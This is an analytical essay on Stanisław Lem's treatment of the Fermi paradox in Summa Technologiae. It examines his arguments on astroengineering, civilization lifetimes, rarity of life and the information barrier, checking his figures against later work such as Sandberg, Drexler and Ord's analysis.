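# Stanisław Lem on the silence of the cosmos: the argument of Summa Technologiae

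## The question Lem asked and what would count as an answer

*Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a long essay on the future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), who is better known for the novel *Solaris*. The title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. Lem wrote the book in 1963 and later described it, in *Lem's Opinion*, as an account of what could happen rather than what would. Most of it concerns the Earth, but Chapter 3, "Civilizations in the Universe", takes up a puzzle that astronomers had only recently begun to discuss in print. The natural sciences suggest that technological life should be common among the stars, yet nobody has found a trace of it. This conflict is now called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The absence is often called *Silentium Universi*, Latin for "the silence of the universe".

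Lem wanted to know where human civilization was heading, and he looked to the stars for evidence. On page 41 of Joanna Zylinska's English translation (University of Minnesota Press, 2013), he compares humanity to a Robinson Crusoe. A young Robinson who watched fish and plants die might guess that he too was mortal. He would learn much more from the smoke of a distant ship or a plane passing over the island, because he could infer a civilization of beings like himself and get some idea of what he might become. If humanity could see other civilizations, it could likewise find out whether its own history is ordinary or an aberration.

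Only civilizations more advanced than ours would be useful for this, so Lem dismisses Mars and Venus in a paragraph. A civilization there at our level would already have noticed the Earth's television broadcasts, which match the Sun's radio output in their waveband. He also sees a danger in getting a clear answer. If all the civilizations we observed had followed the same path, humanity would learn that it has less choice about its future than it supposes.

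Robinson only needs to see the ship's smoke, which nobody sent up for his benefit, and does not need to talk to anyone aboard. Lem is likewise prepared to count signs of a civilization as evidence even if they were not meant as messages.

### Signals and miracles

Most of Lem's astronomy comes from *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962) by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky, the first monograph on the subject as far as Lem knew. Carl Sagan later translated and expanded the book as *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, according to Sonoma State University. In the early 1960s astronomers could infer a planet around another star only if the star was among the nearest and the planet was heavier than Jupiter. They could not look for inhabited worlds directly, and on pages 44 and 45 Lem sets out the two remaining kinds of evidence.

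Two kinds of evidence would count as an answer. One is a signal: a radio message, a beam of light or a physical probe. The other is what Shklovsky called a "miracle", an astronomical phenomenon that no natural process can explain. Lem compares it to a highway across a planet's landscape. Geological processes don't produce highways, so a geologist who found one would conclude that somebody had built it. A miracle is a by-product, like the glow above a large city at night.

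To show across dozens or hundreds of light-years, a by-product has to involve energy on the scale of a star's output. Engineering of that size is "astroengineering", and the usual example is the Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. It is a thin hollow shell around a star, with the radius of the Earth's orbit, and its builders would take the material from the large planets, chiefly Jupiter. The inner face would catch all the star's light. The energy would have to leave again as heat, and in a note on page 376 Lem gives the temperature of that radiation as about 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. An astronomer would therefore look for a star's worth of power arriving as infrared. (Lem himself thought the sphere both absurd and impossible to build.)

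The search for signals had begun in 1960, when Frank Drake's group at Green Bank in the United States took up an idea of Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison and pointed a 27-metre radio telescope at two stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. They were looking for modulation, a regularity that would mean the radio waves carried information, but week after week they recorded only noise. According to Lem, the receiver could have picked up a transmitter like the Earth's best from ten light-years away, and a strong enough one from 1,000 light-years.

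Lem's conclusion on page 46 that there is a "civilization vacuum" around the two stars claims too much. Drake's result excludes only a strong transmitter aimed at the Earth, on the frequencies he chose, while he was listening, so a civilization that wasn't transmitting could still be there. Lem is more careful on page 64, where he calls radio astronomy a young science and expects continued failure to count for more as the instruments improve. The silence still troubled astronomers, because the calculations of Ronald Bracewell and Sebastian von Hoerner put neighbouring civilizations less than ten light-years apart if civilizations last as long as their stars. The absence of miracles was harder to explain than the absence of signals, since we could observe a miracle without any cooperation from the civilization that caused it.

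### How soon a civilization should become visible

Nearly all the authors Lem had read took it as certain that a civilization would reach astroengineering at some stage. The argument he gives on page 45 relies on compound growth. It assumes that the world's energy output grows by 1/3 percent a year, which is modest compared with the growth at the time. According to the English text, output in 2,500 years will be ten billion times greater and will equal 1/10,000 of the power of the Sun.

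The two end points agree with each other. The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev, as *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) recounts, put world consumption in 1964 at $4 \times 10^{12}$ watts. Ten billion times that is $4 \times 10^{22}$ watts, and the Sun emits about $4 \times 10^{26}$. The growth rate is what fails to fit. At a yearly rate $r$, output after $t$ years is $(1+r)^t$ times the present one, so a ten-billion-fold increase in 2,500 years requires

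$$r = 10^{10/2500} - 1 \approx 0.00925,$$

or a little over 0.92 percent a year. At 1/3 percent, output would grow only about 4,100-fold in that time. Lem gives no source for the rate, and the slip could be his own, Shklovsky's or a typesetter's.

It does little harm to the argument. World energy use has actually grown by about 2 percent a year on average in the industrial era, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), and Kardashev assumed 1 percent. Starting from his figure for 1964, the different rates give these times:

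| Growth per year | Years to 1/10,000 of the Sun's power | Years to the Sun's whole power |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 percent (as printed in Lem) | 6,900 | 9,700 |
| 0.925 percent (what Lem's result requires) | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| 1 percent (Kardashev) | 2,300 | 3,200 |
| 2 percent (industrial-era average) | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Each of these periods is very short compared with the billions of years a star lasts. So if growth continues, hardly any civilizations should be at the stage where they have technology but cannot be seen from afar. Humanity is still far from leaving that stage. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts human energy use in 2021 at 19.6 terawatts, about five times Kardashev's figure and about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of the Sun's output.

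The weak point is the assumption that energy use keeps growing. *Kardashev's Conundrum* finds that the 1 percent curve already departs substantially from six decades of data, which makes it a doubtful basis for a forecast over three thousand years. Lem says on the same page as the calculation that nobody knows whether energy use will go on rising for millennia.

Kardashev based a classification of civilizations on the same extrapolation and presented it at a conference in Byurakan, Armenia, in 1964. He was estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter, as *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) explains. A Type I civilization is at about the level of Earth in 1964 and uses $4 \times 10^{19}$ ergs per second. Type II uses the output of its star, $4 \times 10^{33}$ ergs per second, and Type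 III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, $4 \times 10^{44}$ ergs per second.

The English text of Lem's book, on page 72, mistakenly gives the first of these as annual energy use. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) and Ćirković (2016) both quote Kardashev as writing ergs per second. Ten million ergs make a joule, so the annual reading would give all of humanity about 127 kilowatts, the power of a car engine. Lem's figure for the Sun on page 45 is the Type II number, correctly given per second.

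*Starry Messages* (2010) uses a common later definition of Type I, all the starlight that falls on a planet, which for the Earth is $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts. Humanity has passed Kardashev's original threshold but is still about four orders of magnitude short of this one.

Lem reports Kardashev's estimate that a civilization takes several thousand years to go from Type I to Type II, and twenty to a hundred million years to go from Type II to Type III. Steady annual growth of 1 percent would reach Type III in 5,800 years, but this cannot be right, since light takes far longer than that to cross a large galaxy. Other experts objected that even the slower timetable was too fast, because practically every galaxy would have had time to produce a "supercivilization" and the sky would be full of miracles. This widens the problem well beyond Drake's two stars. Shklovsky told the conference that a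 proof that there are no miracles would itself be the greatest miracle, because it would mean that not one of some $10^{21}$ observable stars had a sufficiently developed civilization around it.

### Telling the artificial from the natural

The reasoning so far assumes that astronomers would recognize a miracle if they saw one. Lem doubts this because of Occam's razor, the rule that a theory should not contain more basic concepts than it needs (pp. 53–57). Scientists accept a new basic concept only when something fundamental is at stake. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino, a particle nobody had observed, because without it a conservation law seemed to fail in certain atomic decays. An odd object in the sky is a much less serious problem, since astronomers always have a stock of unexplained phenomena and expect to explain them in time.

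Lem illustrates the point with a walker who finds stones arranged symmetrically on a beach. If the tide arranged them, scientists could discover some unknown hydrodynamics, but they would learn nothing about physics or geology if an earlier walker did it on a whim. A scientist does well to bet on the tide because this keeps the inquiry open, though he will make the same bet even when a person arranged the stones.

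Shklovsky had offered, partly as a joke, an example of what might be alien engineering. Certain rare stars show the spectral lines of technetium, a radioactive element that Lem believed could not occur in nature because it decays within several thousand years. Somebody would therefore have to be sprinkling it on the star, and a few million tons would be enough to make the lines visible. Technetium lasts longer than Lem thought, and astrophysicists now explain the lines more simply, by nuclear reactions inside ageing stars, which make the element and carry it up to the surface. The lines are good evidence about how stars produce elements, and anyone who had accepted the engineering explanation would have missed it.

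Lem adds other possible signs of astroengineering: deliberately triggered supernovae, stars flung out of clusters at hundreds of kilometres a second, and galactic radio noise as the exhaust of photon rockets. All of them also have competing natural explanations. He concludes on page 56 that astronomers may have been looking at astroengineering for some time but could not classify it as such under the rules of their science.

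Occam's razor ranks hypotheses rather than forbidding them, and a natural explanation that keeps failing drops in rank. A hypothesis about engineers can also merit consideration by predicting something specific, as Dyson's did with the 300-kelvin shell. Lem grants that some miracles would be unmistakable, but he replies that they would have to resemble our own activity on a larger scale. A cave dweller, asked what other planets might hold, would have imagined large, well-made flints, and a man of the ancient world might have hoped for galleys with extremely long oars. On this view, a search for Dyson spheres can find only civilizations that grew the way the search's designers expect ours to grow.

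That makes page 64 slightly awkward for Lem, because there he accepts the absence of miracles, just as an astrophysicist does, and says he disputes only the interpretation. If page 56 is right, though, "there are no miracles" is already an interpretation. Astronomers in 1964 could properly report only that they had seen nothing that required engineering to explain it.

Lem makes two more arguments at the end of the chapter, on pages 75 and 76. He points out that observers thought up the Dyson sphere because finding one would settle the question for them, but a real civilization does not generate power in order to be seen. If it works with stars or neutrinos directly, the by-products may look like ordinary stellar activity and camouflage it by accident.

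The other argument is about coding. A message shows a pattern to the extent that it is redundant, meaning that a listener can guess the next symbol from the previous ones. Predictable symbols carry little information and waste capacity. If a sender removes the redundancy, the message looks like noise to anyone who lacks the code. Radio telescopes could therefore already be receiving fragments of "interstellar conversations". Only deliberate call signs, which are simple and repetitive, would stand out, and they would make up a small part of the traffic.

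This holds for any listener, regardless of their scientific habits, so it is stronger than the argument from Occam's razor. But it applies only to signals, since a civilization whose messages look like noise must still give off waste heat.

The opposite error is to mistake a natural object for a civilization. Lem says that Kardashev took some very remote objects for transmitting civilizations, and that the astrophysicists who disagreed were probably right. Lem does not name the objects, but one was very likely the radio source CTA 102, which the SETI Institute's *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* lists as a reported possible Type III civilization. In his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), Lem imagined scientists who do detect a neutrino signal but, according to Centauri Dreams' *Voice of the (SF) Master* (2021), never truly understand it.

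### What can be dated to 1964

The chapter in the English translation differs slightly from the 1964 original. Lem gives the year as 1966 at the start of its last section, "Future Prospects" (pages 71 to 76), and adds "also in 1974" in a note. He had altered the book for the 1967 and 1974 editions. Zylinska says that she translated the fourth edition, from 1974, but Okołowski's *Stanisław Lem* (2003) lists the fourth edition as Lublin 1984. Zylinska also mentions that Lem appended a 1982 essay to the fourth edition, which favours Okołowski's numbering.

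Kardashev's types, the accidental camouflage and the messages that look like noise therefore date from 1966 or later. Robinson, the miracles, Drake's search, the Dyson sphere, the energy calculation, the technetium and Occam's razor all appear in the earlier sections. Those sections seem to date from 1963, because Lem relies mainly on Shklovsky's 1962 book and describes the Soviet radio search as still a plan. He may have revised individual sentences there too, but as far as the text shows, his original argument that recognition is difficult rested on Occam's razor and on the human habit of looking for larger versions of ourselves.

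The Latin phrase *silentium universi* also seems to be later. It does not appear to occur in the English chapter, where Lem writes of the "silence of the stars" on page 57 and otherwise of missing miracles. He used it in "The New Cosmogony", a fictional Nobel lecture from the collection *Doskonała próżnia* ("A Perfect Vacuum"), which Telltale Books' *The New Cosmogony* dates to 1971. In the Czech version, *Nova kosmogonie*, the laureate recalls that the idea of the *silentium universi* gained some popularity at the end of the 1970s, which were still in the future when Lem wrote, and connects it with Drake's listening at Green Bank and the missing traces of astroengineering. *Stanisław Lem the Player* (2021) presents the lecture as an attempt to explain the *silentium universi*. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), credits Lem with both the Latin phrase and the "absence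 of cosmic miracles", citing publications from 1977 and 1984.

Lem's own term in the chapter is "psychozoic vacuum". The psychozoic is the period in which a planet has intelligent, technological life, and he also uses the word for a civilization in that period. On page 64 he treats the vacuum as the fact that needs explaining and sets out three hypotheses.

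## Why Lem rejected self-destruction and rarity

The first hypothesis is that civilizations are rare but long-lived, with fewer than twenty in each galaxy. The second is that they are common but short-lived, because they destroy themselves, degenerate, or end for reasons we do not yet understand. The third is that they are common and long-lived, but their rapid growth stops within about 20,000 years and they then become hard to see. Lem chose the third, largely by eliminating the other two. He directed most of his argument against self-destruction, because Shklovsky, Bracewell and von Hoerner all explained the silence by saying that civilizations are short-lived.

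### Von Hoerner's model

Von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist, published his model in *Science* in 1961, and Lem summarizes it on page 48. In his model, a technological civilization can end in four ways: all life on the planet dies out, only the higher forms die out, the inhabitants degenerate mentally or physically, or they lose interest in science and technology. Von Hoerner chose a probability for each. He gave self-destruction 65 percent, which must cover both kinds of extinction, since the other two causes share 35 percent. He arrived at a mean life of 6,500 years and a distance of 1,000 light-years between neighbouring civilizations. The first civilization we contact would most probably be 12,000 years old, which is more than the mean life because long-lived civilizations can be found over a longer period.

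The link between lifetime and distance is simple geometry, as von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, explains. Let habitable planets lie a typical distance $D_h$ apart, and let each one have a technological civilization for $L$ years out of the $T$ years in which civilizations have been possible. At any moment a fraction $L/T$ of the planets is occupied, so each civilization has $T/L$ times as much space to itself as each planet has. Distance grows as the cube root of volume, which gives

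$$D = D_h \left(\frac{T}{L}\right)^{1/3}.$$

He set $D_h$ at 15 light-years, $T$ at 5 billion years and $L$ at 100,000 years, and got a distance of about 500 light-years. He called the value of $L$ a free guess, but an error of a factor of 1,000 in it would change the distance only tenfold.

Lem's figures follow this rule fairly well. The last column takes his 50 light-years for 100 million years as its starting point:

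| Mean lifetime | Distance in Lem (light-years) | Distance by the cube-root rule (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years (about a star's life) | under 10 | 11 |
| 100 million years | 50 | 50 |
| 20,000 years | 1,000 | 860 |
| 6,500 years | 1,000 | 1,240 |

*Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, has a similar pattern in its table of search distances, which gives 160 light-years if civilizations last a million years and 16 if they last a billion. The cube root also explains why the astronomers arrived at such short lifetimes. To move the neighbours from ten light-years away to 1,000, they had to cut the lifetime by a factor of a million.

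Lem started from the premise that 1 star in 150 has planets, which makes a billion planetary systems in the galaxy, and he treated all of these as capable of producing life. His figure was far too low for planets in general. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that different methods are converging on nearly every star having planets. For rocky planets at a suitable distance from their star, it uses a range of 0.1 to 1 per planetary system, which is 15 to 150 times Lem's figure. If every such planet produced a civilization, von Hoerner could keep neighbouring civilizations 1,000 light-years apart only by reducing their mean lifetime from 6,500 years to somewhere between 43 and 430. Humanity has already had radio for more than a century. Modern planet counts therefore make self-destruction a worse explanation than it was in 1964, if suitable planets regularly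 produce intelligent life.

### Would a few survivors be enough?

Lem's main reply is that even if civilizations last a few thousand years on average, some could last much longer. On page 52 he supposes that 990 million of the galaxy's billion planets have only short technological eras, and that civilizations on just 1,000 of the other ten million develop for hundreds of millions of years. On page 67 he argues that a few unusually old civilizations would transform the galaxy, whereas a few unusually fast molecules in a gas make no difference to the rest.

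The times involved bear him out. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. No survivor would have to go that far. If the 1,000 were spread evenly over the disc, each would have a region about 1,600 light-years in radius and could reach the edge of it in 160,000 years. Stops along the way would lengthen this, but there is plenty of time. Most estimates for settling the whole galaxy are around 10 million years, according to Sandberg and colleagues, though the full range runs from less than a million to 10 billion. (In a note on page 372 Lem speaks of thousands of years, which is too short even for light.)

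If $N$ civilizations arise and each has an independent chance $p$ of surviving, the chance that none survives is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

With a billion civilizations, the chance that none survive reaches one half only if each one's chance of surviving, $p$, is about 7 in 10 billion. A cause of death would have to kill civilizations almost without exception, and Lem objects on page 49 that this turns a statistical rule into fatalism. Sandberg and colleagues likewise say that the self-destruction of 99 percent of civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox.

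But this depends on $N$ being large. If only 100 civilizations had ever arisen in the galaxy, and each had a 99 percent chance of dying out, there would be a 37 percent chance that none survived. Lem considers rarity and self-destruction separately, so he misses the possibility that civilizations are fairly rare and also usually die young.

He also needs the risk of death to fall with age, because otherwise there would be no million-year-old survivors to explain. Suppose that civilizations last 6,500 years on average and face the same risk every year. The chance of lasting a million years is then $e^{-154}$, or about $10^{-67}$, and the oldest of a billion civilizations would reach only about 135,000 years.

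Lem argues on page 67 that the risk does fall as a civilization ages. People become more likely to die as they get older because of how their bodies are built, but a society has no such built-in limit. As it learns more, it gets better at homeostasis, or keeping itself stable while its surroundings change. How much this helps depends on how fast the risk drops. If the risk halves each time a civilization's age doubles, and half of all civilizations survive each doubling, then 1 in 100,000 of those that reach 1,000 years will also reach 100 million, or 10,000 out of a billion.

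Knowledge also brings new dangers, such as the atomic bomb. Von Hoerner supposed that weapon systems become obsolete every seven years and that each change carries a 10 percent chance of war. On those assumptions, war becomes more likely than not after 46 years, and only about three civilizations in ten million would avoid it for 1,000 years. A civilization that lasts that long must have ended its arms race, so survivors probably do face a lower risk than young civilizations. This supports Lem but doesn't show how many civilizations survive.

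Lem also thought that von Hoerner had mistaken the Cold War for a law of nature. On pages 50 and 51 he imagines that Hitler had kept the Jewish physicists in Germany and got the bomb first. Wars might then have left humanity decimated but united under one power. Two equal nuclear blocs were only one possible outcome, and on other planets a single dominant power may be just as common. Lem concludes on page 53 that von Hoerner was projecting "modern man's anxieties" onto the universe.

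Lem's diagnosis may correctly describe where the hypothesis came from, but the hypothesis could still be true. Lem concedes that technology may typically develop faster than a society's ability to govern itself, which is much of what von Hoerner's argument requires. The historical example is more useful than the diagnosis because, if some worlds never enter a nuclear standoff, their civilizations can survive.

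### Whether survivors expand, and whether risks are shared

This reasoning also assumes that the survivors spread out and become visible. Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that even perfect technology would not let a species solve its population problem by settling other stars. Ships cannot exceed the speed of light, so the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, and a population that grows by a fixed percentage each year soon outgrows it. A long-lived civilization must therefore learn to limit its numbers at home, and once it has, overcrowding is no longer a reason to leave. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) makes the related suggestion that we see nobody because civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth.

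These are good objections to rapid expansion, but very slow expansion would also fill the galaxy. Going from one star to 150 billion takes about 37 doublings. Over 100 million years, that means one doubling every 2.7 million years, a pace that would hardly strain a civilization's resources. To stay out of sight, survivors and any colonies they had founded would need to give up expansion almost entirely.

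Lem proposes more or less this in his third hypothesis, which creates a difficulty for him. If old civilizations stop expanding, the 1,000 survivors in his example could exist without our seeing them, and the lack of "miracles" would no longer count against widespread self-destruction. His argument works against someone who believes that civilizations keep growing until disaster strikes, but it does not show that most civilizations survive. Von Hoerner himself had changed his mind by 1973. He now thought the most likely explanation was that crises force civilizations to stabilize and that their interests move away from technology, which is quite close to Lem's own view.

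The formula for survivors also assumes that each civilization's fate is independent of the others'. If every civilization eventually made the same fatal discovery, the number of civilizations would make no difference. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such a discovery exists should put the chance of an empty galaxy at 10 percent or more, even if a billion civilizations have arisen. Lem calls universal extinction a premise "plucked out of thin air" (p. 67). Nobody has identified such a discovery, and nuclear weapons are a poor candidate if Lem's remarks about history are right, but that doesn't rule one out.

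Some natural events could also affect many planets at once. Sandberg and colleagues considered gamma-ray bursts, which can irradiate a large region of the galaxy, and panspermia, the spread of life from one planet to another. They found that these correlations had only a modest effect on their estimates.

### Cod eggs and dice

On page 57 Lem discusses the argument of a Soviet scientist, Baumsztejn, who held that civilizations last for billions of years but hardly ever arise. A cod lays about three million eggs, and although each has a tiny chance of becoming an adult fish, one or two probably will. Similarly, one player is unlikely to throw ten sixes with ten dice, but if a billion people play, somebody will. Baumsztejn concluded that only a few of the galaxy's billion planets, and perhaps only the Earth, had produced intelligent life. He pointed to the long series of conditions behind human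 evolution, including a large moon to cause tides, the decline of the reptiles and the ice ages.

The dice example shows how much such an estimate depends on the number of chance events assumed. The chance of throwing ten sixes with ten dice is 1 in about 60 million, so a billion players would produce about 16 winners. With twelve dice, the expected number of winners drops to 0.46, and probably nobody wins. Baumsztejn had no way of knowing how many chance events evolution required.

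Lem objected instead that when an egg fails to develop it is gone, whereas if primates had not given rise to humans, rodents might still have produced an intelligent species. Evolution goes round obstacles as a river does. If it fails on land, it continues in the water, and when one branch dies out, others take its place. Evolution also repeats itself. Whales came to resemble fish, and some turtles lost their shells and later grew new ones from different tissue. Lem thought Baumsztejn had shown only that creatures like us are rare, because the exact course of the Earth's evolution is unlikely to recur.

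Lem's reply is right about what happens after life has begun, but it doesn't answer Baumsztejn's claim that life rarely begins.

Lem has doubts even about the later stages. Insects have existed for about as long as vertebrates and have over 700,000 species, compared with 8,000 for vertebrates, yet none developed intelligence (p. 63). He suspects that early features of their construction ruled it out. He also cites dolphins, which are intelligent but never took control of the oceans, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's example of a clever rat that learns where the food is and dies when somebody poisons the food. Lem concludes that intelligence is possible but not inevitable, and that the right conditions for it are "most likely not an exception" among planets. He gives no figures for this, and the insect example is equally consistent with a much more pessimistic conclusion.

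### What we can learn from one inhabited planet

Lem rejects rarity because he believes we are typical. The Sun is an ordinary star in an ordinary part of an ordinary galaxy, so he infers on page 46 that our civilization is ordinary too. On page 72 he says that an empty universe would mean a crack in the laws of nature somewhere between the formation of stars and the rise of intelligence. Ćirković calls the same principle Copernicanism, and his *Fermi's Paradox* treats the silence as a challenge to it.

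But an observer can find the Sun near the edge of a galaxy or near the centre, while he cannot find himself on a planet where life never began. Suppose that a suitable planet produces observers with probability $p$, and that the universe is large enough for this to happen somewhere. Those observers will find life on their own planet whether $p$ is one in ten or one in a trillion trillion, so finding it gives them no reason to prefer one value to the other.

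Von Hoerner made this point in 1973 about planetary systems. He wrote that with a single example, "average" is the best guess, but we have no idea how wrong it may be. He added that nobody could have asked the question without a planet to live on. Still, he thought it would be megalomania to believe we are the only intelligent beings.

Sandberg and colleagues regard life's early appearance on Earth as weak evidence that life starts easily. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, it will mostly appear on planets where life happened to begin early, so intelligent observers should expect to find an early start on their own planet even if life rarely starts.

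Lem says on page 65 that rarity contradicts the accepted theory of how planetary systems form and how life develops in them. This was a good argument about planets, and later discoveries have strengthened it, but there was no accepted theory about life for rarity to contradict. Kaplan (1971) reports in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, translated from a 1969 Soviet book, that most authorities thought life fairly likely to begin on a suitable planet. He calls the opposite view "equally valid" because neither side had any proof.

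### How uncertain the origin of life is

Sandberg and colleagues tried to measure what this ignorance does to the expected number of civilizations. They used the Drake equation,

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L,$$

where $N$ is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy and $R_*$ is the number of stars formed each year. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, and the fractions of these on which life begins, intelligence follows and a civilization becomes detectable. $L$ is how long it remains so.

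People usually use a single best guess for each factor. To show why this misleads, the paper takes nine factors that could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If each is set to 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilizations, and the chance that it is empty is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several low values sometimes occur together.

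In the real equation, the largest uncertainty is in $f_l$, the origin of life. Nobody knows how fast the necessary chemistry happens or how much of a planet is suitable for it, and the paper puts the combined uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. It models the rate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives $N$ a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32, with a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

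Lem raises another objection to rarity on page 65, where he points out that even if each galaxy has only a few civilizations, those in older galaxies should have had time for visible astroengineering. That is a problem for Baumsztejn's kind of rarity, with one or several civilizations per galaxy, but not for the second figure, which would make life so rare that the other galaxies are empty too.

The percentages depend heavily on the width of the bell curve. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude puts about 41 percent of the probability below one origin of life per hundred billion planets, even before considering the other factors. The result reflects our ignorance and would change if chemists could narrow the range. But Sandberg and colleagues also combined other researchers' published estimates for each factor, without using this curve, and still found a 30 percent chance that we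 are alone in the galaxy.

When they then took the silence into account, the chance that we are alone rose to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe, depending on which observations they used. The absence of settlers raised the chance far more than failed searches for signals from nearby stars, which had little effect. The same observations cut the median for $f_l$ by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but the median lifetime by a factor of 2 at most. On this analysis, the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence about whether civilizations destroy themselves.

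According to the paper, that inference would change if $f_c$, the fraction of civilizations that are detectable, were radically uncertain. The paper's model assumes that $f_c$ is between 1 and 100 percent, but on Lem's third hypothesis it could be close to zero. If Lem is right, we can learn much less from the silence. We could still be alone, though. With every factor except $f_l$ set to the most optimistic published value, the chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty is 41 percent, even before taking into account any observations of the sky.

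In the note on pages 372 and 373, Lem dismisses self-destruction as absurdly deterministic and rarity as contrary to the uniformity of nature. He calls the isolation of civilizations the most probable remaining explanation. His case against rarity is too weak to support that conclusion, and he nearly admits this later in the chapter, where he allows that we could be alone in our galaxy (p. 73). The third hypothesis, isolation, therefore needs independent evidence that growth ends. Lem believed he could already find the beginnings of such evidence in the science of his day.

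## Lem's own explanation: growth ends and civilizations turn inward

Lem's evidence was the growth of science. In "Return to Earth", the opening section of chapter 4 of *Summa Technologiae*, he says that his forecasts are now far more plausible than his remarks about other worlds, because they start from well-researched facts (p. 77). One of his sources was *Science since Babylon* by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the 17th century, and Lem knew of nothing else that had grown so fast for so long.

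### Science runs out of people

Lem treats science as a channel that carries information from the world to a civilization, with each scientist adding a little capacity. More scientists bring in more information, which raises more questions, and answering them takes more scientists. Eventually the planet runs out of people to recruit. Science can then grow only as fast as the population, while open questions keep multiplying. Lem calls this limit the "information barrier" (p. 83). He compares researchers to a line of people advancing into ever wider country. The gaps between neighbours stay the same while recruits keep joining, but widen when no more recruits join.

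Lem's dates are rough. He says on page 79 that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, and on page 84 that the number of scientists doubles every ten years. Fifty years of doubling at that rate is a 32-fold increase, so about 100 million people would have had to be scientists in 1964. If the number started at a few million, it would take about a century to reach the whole population. He also expects the number of journals to rise from 100,000 to a million by 2000, but doubling every fifteen years would produce only about 530,000. These errors change the date of the barrier but don't remove it. Lem expected the curve to start bending 30 to 70 years ahead (p. 85), which means between about 1994 and 2034.

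Discoveries grow more slowly than the number of people looking for them. According to Lem they double every thirty years, so the number of discoveries per scientist changes as

$$\frac{2^{t/30}}{2^{t/10}} = 2^{-t/15},$$

and halves every fifteen years. Put another way, it takes eight times as many scientists to make twice as many discoveries.

Lem's figures suggest that science would slow enormously, but not stop, once the number of scientists levelled off. One simple way to reproduce his two rates is to assume that the effort a new discovery takes rises with the square of the number already made. A fixed number of scientists would then take about 100 years to double the stock of discoveries and another 800 to double it again.

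Lem worried more about the choices this would force on people. Somebody would have to decide which research to drop without knowing which would prove useful. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, and says that a group that buys only half the tickets may win nothing (p. 80). But the chance of that is about 1 in $10^{301}$, and half the tickets would almost certainly win close to half the prizes. The comparison works better if a few of the prizes are worth more than all the others together, as one could say of penicillin or X-rays.

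Later evidence supports Lem on falling returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, although they measured economic growth per unit of research rather than discoveries. Evidence of a shortage of people is harder to find, since the number of researchers in the world has continued to rise. Lem himself saw no slowdown in the 1990s. He also called the barrier the "megabit bomb" ("megabyte" in the English translation), and he reused that name as the title of a 1999 essay collection. *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej I* (Sugiera, 2015) recounts that he wrote there that the explosion was accelerating and turning into a gigabit or terabit one. But he was thinking of the internet, and the amount of data can grow while discoveries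 slow down.

Artificial researchers could make up for a shortage of human ones, and by 2026 AI systems were doing some research tasks on their own. Lem expected an "army of artificial scientists" but thought it would only defer the crisis, because their number cannot grow forever either (p. 86). At one doubling every ten years, a thousandfold increase in researchers would delay the crisis by only a century.

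But there is room for many such increases. Suppose that an artificial researcher runs on 100 watts. The Sun's output could then support $4 \times 10^{24}$ of them, and reaching that number from ten million would take nearly 600 years of doubling. By then the civilization would be using all the light of its star, like the builders of a Dyson sphere. So a civilization that postponed the crisis this way for as long as possible would become visible before the crisis came. Lem's explanation works only if growth ends earlier, for some other reason.

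### A game with three outcomes

Lem describes what happens at the barrier as a game between Civilization and Nature, which a civilization can win, draw or lose (pp. 85–89).

To win, a civilization must find a way of gaining knowledge that does not pass through any brain, human or electronic. Lem's model is heredity, in which a species builds up information about its surroundings in its genes without any member working it out. He proposes to do the same with scientific theories and calls this "information farming" (pp. 237–267).

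The farmers would begin with several trillion large synthetic molecules that can grow and change, chosen because their early changes run parallel to some process in the outside world. At intervals, a "sieve" would compare the molecules with the state of that process, and only those that had predicted it correctly would go on to the next sieve. The molecules left at the end would be working models of the process. A second generation would then model the first, each molecule omitting some variables. If a molecule still predicted correctly, the variables it omitted didn't matter, and its structure would amount to a theory of the whole class of processes. People could use the theory without understanding how the molecules had arrived at it. Machine learning is somewhat similar, since a program adjusts itself until its predictions fit the data and may be useful even if nobody understands it in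 detail. Lem admits that he has no idea how to make the molecules.

A civilization that won would have no barrier left, and Lem gives no reason why it should then stop increasing its energy use or disappear from view.

Lem calls a draw "encystment". The civilization has enough energy for millions of years, but it knows that it can never learn everything about Nature. If it keeps trying, science may split into such narrow specialities that the civilization loses control of its own homeostasis. It therefore builds "a world within a world", an artificial reality with no direct connection to the natural one. It goes on developing there, but an observer in space sees nothing (p. 87).

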